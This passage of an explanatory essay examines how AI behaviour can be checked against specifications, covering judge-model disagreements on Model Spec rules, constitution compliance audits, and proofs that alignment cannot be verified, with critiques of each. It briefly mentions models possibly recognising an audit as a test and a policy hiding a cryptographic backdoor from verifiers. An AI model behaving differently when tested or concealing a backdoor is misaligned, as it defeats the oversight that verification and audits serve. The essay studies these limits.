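Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-assessment algorithm and received a simplified educational example. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the response because it revealed nothing proprietary, but o3 considered it financial advice without the necessary disclaimer. In another, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the response because it contained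 no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omissions.

### Judging rules together or separately

An LTL checker gets the same answer whether it checks a list of rules as a whole or one by one. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that model judges often don't. Six judges assessed 500 scenarios against rules from a simplified, 57-rule version of the Model Spec, both all at once and separately. The results conflicted in roughly 10–30% of scenarios when there were two rules and in 40–80% when there were all 57.

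In one scenario, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the response says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about regulated advice, but none when given the whole list of rules.

When a judge gave a verdict on every rule in a single reply, its verdicts on individual rules changed, nearly always towards leniency. The change was statistically significant for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge. The overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones, so errors in combining them weren't the cause. All six judges became more lenient on some rules, three of which rank among the Model Spec's most important, including one about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm.

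Some of the conflict may come from errors in the separate verdicts. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of single-rule checks, and these errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false report 68% of the time. Neither method is known to be correct, so neither can be used to measure the other's errors.

Liao and colleagues reduced the conflict in two ways, by training the judge and by rewriting the rules. Training one judge to make its overall verdict match its separate verdicts cut the conflict rate from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules while keeping a judge fixed resolved the conflict in about 20% of scenarios and created a new one in 4%. The rewritten rulebooks state which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. The original Model Spec also ranks its instructions. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes this ranking as a chain of command,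 and adds that the preamble about the company's goals still matters when it is unclear how a rule applies.

### How much of the difficulty is computation

Lack of computing power explains little of the disagreement in these experiments. Assessing a reply against 57 separate rules takes only 57 queries, yet the judges still reach different verdicts. In Young's example, checking all eight combinations takes almost no work and leaves five possible interpretations. The developer can choose between them, but more computing power would not help.

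Models can disagree about how a rule applies because the rule is undetermined or because they make random errors. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same model with runs of different models. Repeated runs of the same model agreed 87.0% of the time on whether a principle applied and 80.5% of the time on which response the principle favoured. Different models, using a revised set of principles, agreed 80.9% and 73.0% of the time. On this rough comparison, repeating a question to one model produces about 70% as much disagreement as switching models. But a vague principle could also make one model's answers vary between runs, so the 70% may not all be random error.

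Tests of compliance depend on the chosen interpretation too. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197, and uses an auditing agent to pressure models in long conversations. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On the Model Spec, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The audit can't rule out that newer models did better partly because they recognised the test.

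These rates come from a sample of conversations and depend on how one auditing process interpreted the rules. To prove that a model never breaks "do not help with serious harm" on any prompt, developers would first have to settle what the rule means. If they used a judge model's outputs to define it, a verifier would then have to analyse both models on every possible input. For some classes of transformers, that problem is EXPSPACE-hard or undecidable.

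## Proofs that alignment cannot be verified, and what they hold fixed

Since 2025, several papers have claimed to prove that nobody can verify whether an advanced AI system is aligned. Each proof holds some things fixed and lets others vary, so one can ask whether the hardness it describes comes from the system or the specification. Many rest on a theorem about programs that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

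### Simple rules and arbitrary programs

Rice's theorem concerns the behaviour of programs, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. A behavioural property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for every such property, no algorithm can decide which programs have it.

The proof uses the same construction as Nayebi's undecidability result for corrigible agents. Suppose the rule is "never output the word 'delete'", and let A be a program that silently runs another program Q and then outputs "delete". A obeys the rule if and only if Q runs forever, so an algorithm that could check every program against the rule would solve the halting problem.

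The proof needs only small changes to cover other rules. For example, a program that outputs nothing breaks the rule "always give an answer", so A should end by doing something that obeys that rule.

The proof assumes only that some program obeys the rule and another breaks it. The rule stays fixed and can be very simple, while the programs vary. All the hardness therefore comes from the programs, and simplifying the specification language can't remove it as long as the language can still express at least one non-trivial rule about behaviour.

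The theorem doesn't cover rules about a program's text, such as a limit on its length, or about its running time. To find out whether a program outputs "delete" within its first million steps on a given input, one can run it for that many steps. The theorem also doesn't apply to one particular program, because the right answer is then either yes or no, and one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" or "print no", is correct. The problem is undecidable only because one algorithm has to handle infinitely many programs.

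### Versions for finite systems

Real computers are finite, so researchers have looked for similar theorems about circuits, which always produce an answer. Rice's theorem does not carry over directly, because some non-trivial properties of a circuit's behaviour are easy to check. For example, evaluating the circuit once shows whether it outputs 1 when every input is 0.

Borchert and Stephan therefore studied counting properties, such as "the circuit accepts nothing", which depend only on how many inputs a circuit accepts. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* credits them with starting this line of research. They proved that every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard, which is a weaker result than NP-hardness. UP is the class of NP problems in which a yes answer has exactly one short proof.

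Gamard and colleagues proved a broader theorem in *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs* (2023). It covers automata networks, which consist of many small components that update their states according to each other's states. A circuit describes the network, and the property concerns the graph of all its configurations and the transitions between them. Properties are written in monadic second-order logic, which can refer to single configurations and to sets of them, and can therefore express reachability. Every fixed property in this logic is NP-hard or coNP-hard to check, provided it is non-trivial in a suitable technical sense.

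A 3-SAT formula with 30 variables can be turned into a network of 31 components that has the property "some configuration never changes" if and only if the formula has a solution. Thirty of the components hold true-or-false values that never change, and the last one flips at every step unless these values satisfy the formula. The network's description is about as long as the formula, but the network has 2³¹ configurations, more than two billion.

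This hardness depends on the short description. *Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions* (2026) cites Courcelle's theorem, which says that any fixed property in the same logic can be checked in linear time if the graph is listed explicitly and its structure is simple enough.

The choice of property also matters more for finite systems than for arbitrary programs. In block-parallel networks, where some components can update several times per step, many questions are PSPACE-complete, including whether the transition graph contains a given pattern. But *Foundations of block-parallel automata networks* (2025) proves that some non-trivial properties are easier than PSPACE-complete ones, unless PSPACE equals a class that most theorists believe is much smaller.

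### Alignment theorems based on known hardness

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, lists three properties that a verifier should have:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs.
- Tractability: it runs in polynomial time.

Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these but not all three. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues if P differs from NP. For transformers that write out their reasoning, the proof cites Rice's theorem. In both cases the rule can stay fixed while the system varies, so the hardness comes from the system, but the result isn't new.

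Agarwal adds two barriers, and both arguments have gaps. One concerns a network's internal structure. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, rearranges the internal values but doesn't change the output for any input. Agarwal assumes that one of two such networks can be aligned and the other misaligned, so a verifier that treats them alike must be wrong about one of them. But the main theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on what a network computes, which means the two networks can't differ in alignment, so no definition of alignment satisfies both assumptions.

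The evidence for this barrier mostly concerns systems that behave alike in training but differently elsewhere. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, and the agents learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. An agent that seeks the coin would behave differently once the coin moved, so testing both kinds of agent on all inputs would distinguish them.

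The other barrier concerns finite evidence. Agarwal argues that a polynomial-time verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and that two networks can produce the same outputs on all of these and differ elsewhere. This limits testing, but a verifier that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as a single linear program does for a network without ReLU neurons.

Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is NP-hard for networks whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so Agarwal's suggestion that restricting the inputs to a bounded region makes sound verification tractable is also misleading. Giving up completeness does make it tractable. A solver can calculate linear bounds once and answer "unknown" when they are too loose, which is sound and fast but leaves some safe networks without a certificate.

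Agarwal acknowledges that each barrier was already well established and presents their combination as the contribution. The combination does not show that networks are harder to verify than was already known.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula and constructs a policy that causes harm on exactly those inputs that make the formula false, so the policy is safe if and only if the formula is always true. Again the rule, "never cause harm", is fixed and trivial to check on any single output, so the hardness comes from the policy. Froese and colleagues prove a more specific coNP-completeness result for neural networks, which holds even with only one hidden layer.

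Yao also claims that the safe policies of a ReLU network have measure zero, so that randomly chosen weights would almost certainly be unsafe, but this isn't true in general. If a network computes y = w·x for inputs between 0 and 1, and only outputs above 1 are harmful, then every weight w up to 1 is safe. Yao notes in the proof sketch that the boundary between safe and unsafe networks is thin, but that doesn't make the safe region thin. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 0.01. If that set had measure zero, sampling would almost certainly have found none.

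Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI system searches for the rare situations in which its safety rules fail. This is a good reason to check every input of a given system, but coNP-hardness concerns the worst case over systems, and a system that searches for loopholes isn't necessarily hard to analyse. The worst case over systems matters most when someone builds a system to defeat the verifier. Yao describes one such system, a policy with a cryptographic backdoor that nobody can find without breaking the encryption.

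Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Agarwal and Yao but adds no theorem about verification. The paper lists the PSPACE-completeness of LTL model checking alongside the hardness results for ReLU networks and transformers, although the hardness has different causes in the two cases. Shorter formulas make LTL checking easier on an explicitly described system, but the network results hold even for one simple rule. Großmann accepts that these are all worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easy to verify.

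Großmann's more distinctive argument is about the specification. People disagree about values, their values change, and AI systems may influence the values by which people later judge them. This is a problem of deciding what S should be in M ⊨ S, and a faster verifier wouldn't solve it.

### Systems that modify themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a hypothetical system that can compute anything a program can and can rewrite its own code. For a system that stays the same, the paper applies Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, including some true statements that a program is safe.

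Gumbau Mezquita argues that limiting AI to finite machines does not avoid these results. The argument responds to a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to use only architectures that are guaranteed to halt. It relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which sentences of first-order logic are true in every finite structure. The proof of the theorem represents a Turing machine as a sentence that describes a finite grid of times and tape positions, the machine's starting configuration, its transition rules and a moment at which it halts. The sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if the machine halts.

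The only input to Trakhtenbrot's problem is a sentence, so formally the hardness comes from the specification, although the sentence encodes a complete machine. The problem also covers all finite structures, whereas a developer usually wants to know about one. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that a single finite system can still be checked in principle, though doing so can be PSPACE-hard. When the rule is first-order and the system is listed explicitly, even that hardness comes from the length of the rule, as in Vardi's results for databases.

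Gumbau Mezquita answers that checking a system isn't enough if it can modify itself. The paper represents self-modification as a function that maps each program to its successor, and proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether a safety property will still hold after the change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "remains safe after the change". The safety property and the update function are fixed and the program varies, so the hardness again comes from the system.

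From this the paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, which is too strong. A fixed gateway that the agent can't modify still blocks every command to delete the log, however the agent rewrites itself. The system could also install an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version obeys the rule. Every later version then obeys it, even though nobody can predict which updates the system will propose. Gumbau Mezquita discusses both methods and says they sacrifice generality, but the sacrifice is small for the rule about the log.

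The paper also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. The argument doesn't apply to a supervisor that only checks proofs or blocks certain commands, because such a supervisor can be a small, simple program.

### When the cost lies in the specification

In Nayebi's work on agreement, the hardness comes from the specification. A group of N agents, which can be people or AI systems, have private information about M objectives. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) states that in some cases the agents must exchange on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits, however much computing power they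 have.

The bound measures how much a group must communicate to agree on the value of outcomes. That agreement would come before writing a specification, and this setting contains no system to check.

The proof appears in an earlier version, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Each objective in the proof is the sum of one private number per agent, divided by a constant. For two agents to agree on the sum, one has to send the other roughly log(1/ε) bits about its number. The proof multiplies this by the number of pairs of agents, which is where N² comes from.

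However, one message can serve many pairs. The agents could send rounded versions of their numbers to a coordinator, who adds them up and sends the total back to everyone. With 100 agents, one objective and ε = 0.01, messages of 14 bits are precise enough, so 198 messages use 2,772 bits. Counting each of the 4,950 pairs separately gives almost 28,000 bits. For these sums, the number of bits grows only in proportion to N·log(N/ε), so the example doesn't establish the N² bound.

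The number of bits exchanged still grows with the number of objectives and agents, because every agent must send some information about every objective. But the total is manageable for moderate numbers. Even the formula with N² gives only about 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, for 1,000 objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.001. The total becomes impractical if the number of objectives is exponentially large, as it might be in an attempt to encode all human values. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives, and proposes corrigibility as one such set.

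The number of possible situations, D, also matters because the time bound for Nayebi's algorithm is exponential in D for agents with limited computing power. This exponential growth comes from the size of the world that the objectives describe, so reducing the number of objectives doesn't remove it.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to derive a limit from the amount of information in a single case. A case x consists of an input, the AI system's output and the policy that the output must satisfy. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that every sound proof system has a threshold for n above which it can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n".

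The proof assumes the opposite, that for some large n the system can prove a statement of the form K(x) > n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found such a statement, and print its x. The program only needs to contain the proof system, which has a fixed length, and the number n, which takes about log n bits. Because n is large, this program would be shorter than n bits and still print x, which contradicts K(x) > n.

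The argument doesn't depend on compliance. The proof would still work if "x complies with the policy" were replaced with "2 + 2 = 4", because the unprovable part is K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin proved this limit on provability in 1974. Compliance can still be provable. For example, if the policy is "the output is at most 10", the input is a million random digits and the output is 3, then x is very complex, but checking the output takes one comparison.

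Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. This is false for any policy where a program can check whether a given case complies, since running the program on a compliant case proves that it complies. Hasan also notes that the policy can be simple, because varied inputs and outputs are enough to make cases complex. The theorem therefore doesn't show that specifications make verification hard.

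| Result | Fixed | Varies | Source of the hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Any non-trivial rule about behaviour | Program | System |
| Gamard and colleagues | Property of the transition graph | Network | System and its short description |
| Agarwal (computational part), Yao | Simple rule about outputs | Network or policy | System |
| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | The class of all finite structures | Sentence | Specification, with a machine encoded in it |
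| Gumbau Mezquita on self-modification | Rule and update function | Program | System |
| Nayebi on agreement | No system to check | Objectives and agents | Agreeing on the specification |
| Hasan | Proof system | Single case | Proving that the case is complex |

### Building a system together with its proof

The results about systems concern algorithms that must handle any system they are given. A developer needs only one system that works and a proof that it meets its specification. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program can check a finished proof line by line. If the developer can't prove that a design meets the specification, they can change the design. Neither Rice's theorem nor NP-hardness rules this out. Gödel's theorem means that some safe programs have no proof in a given formal system, but the developer can choose a different program.

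Engineers have built large systems this way. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked correctness proof in the proof assistant Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked correctness proof too. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

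AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing them, because a small, reliable checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, working with engineers from the formal-methods company Theorem, had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

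The proofs run to about 180 million lines. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, writing them by hand would take 18,000 person-years, although machine-written proofs may be much longer than necessary. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

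Most of this software already existed, and its programmers hadn't designed it for verification, so the result is stronger evidence than seL4 that ordinary programs can be far easier to verify than the worst case. The project also included an interpreter for part of Python that was written with verification in mind.

### What the proofs leave unspecified

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 test programs that call the libraries. The proofs guarantee that, for every input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

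A tool produced the specification by converting existing tests into formal statements. The specification leaves out most of what users want from a library. For example, a decompression library that always returned an empty file would pass if it didn't crash and the test didn't check the result. The guarantee also covers only the functions that the tests call, and it assumes that the processor and operating system behave as the proof models them.

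For zlib, a widely used compression format, Claude proved the stronger property that the Linux kernel's implementation follows the published standard, RFC 1950. This was possible because engineers had already specified the format in detail.

A proof checker can't detect that a theorem states the wrong thing. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how mistakes in the definitions underlying a proof made some theorems weaker than intended. The proofs were valid, and the team found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people review the statements.

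All these proofs concern software that an AI system analysed or wrote, not the AI system itself. Training adjusts a language model's weights until the model scores well, but it doesn't produce a proof. Developers therefore can't yet build a large model together with its proof, as engineers did with seL4. They can do this for the software around the model, such as a gateway that blocks forbidden commands or a checker that accepts the model's code only if it comes with a valid proof. Both need a formal rule, and nobody has one for "do not help with serious harm".
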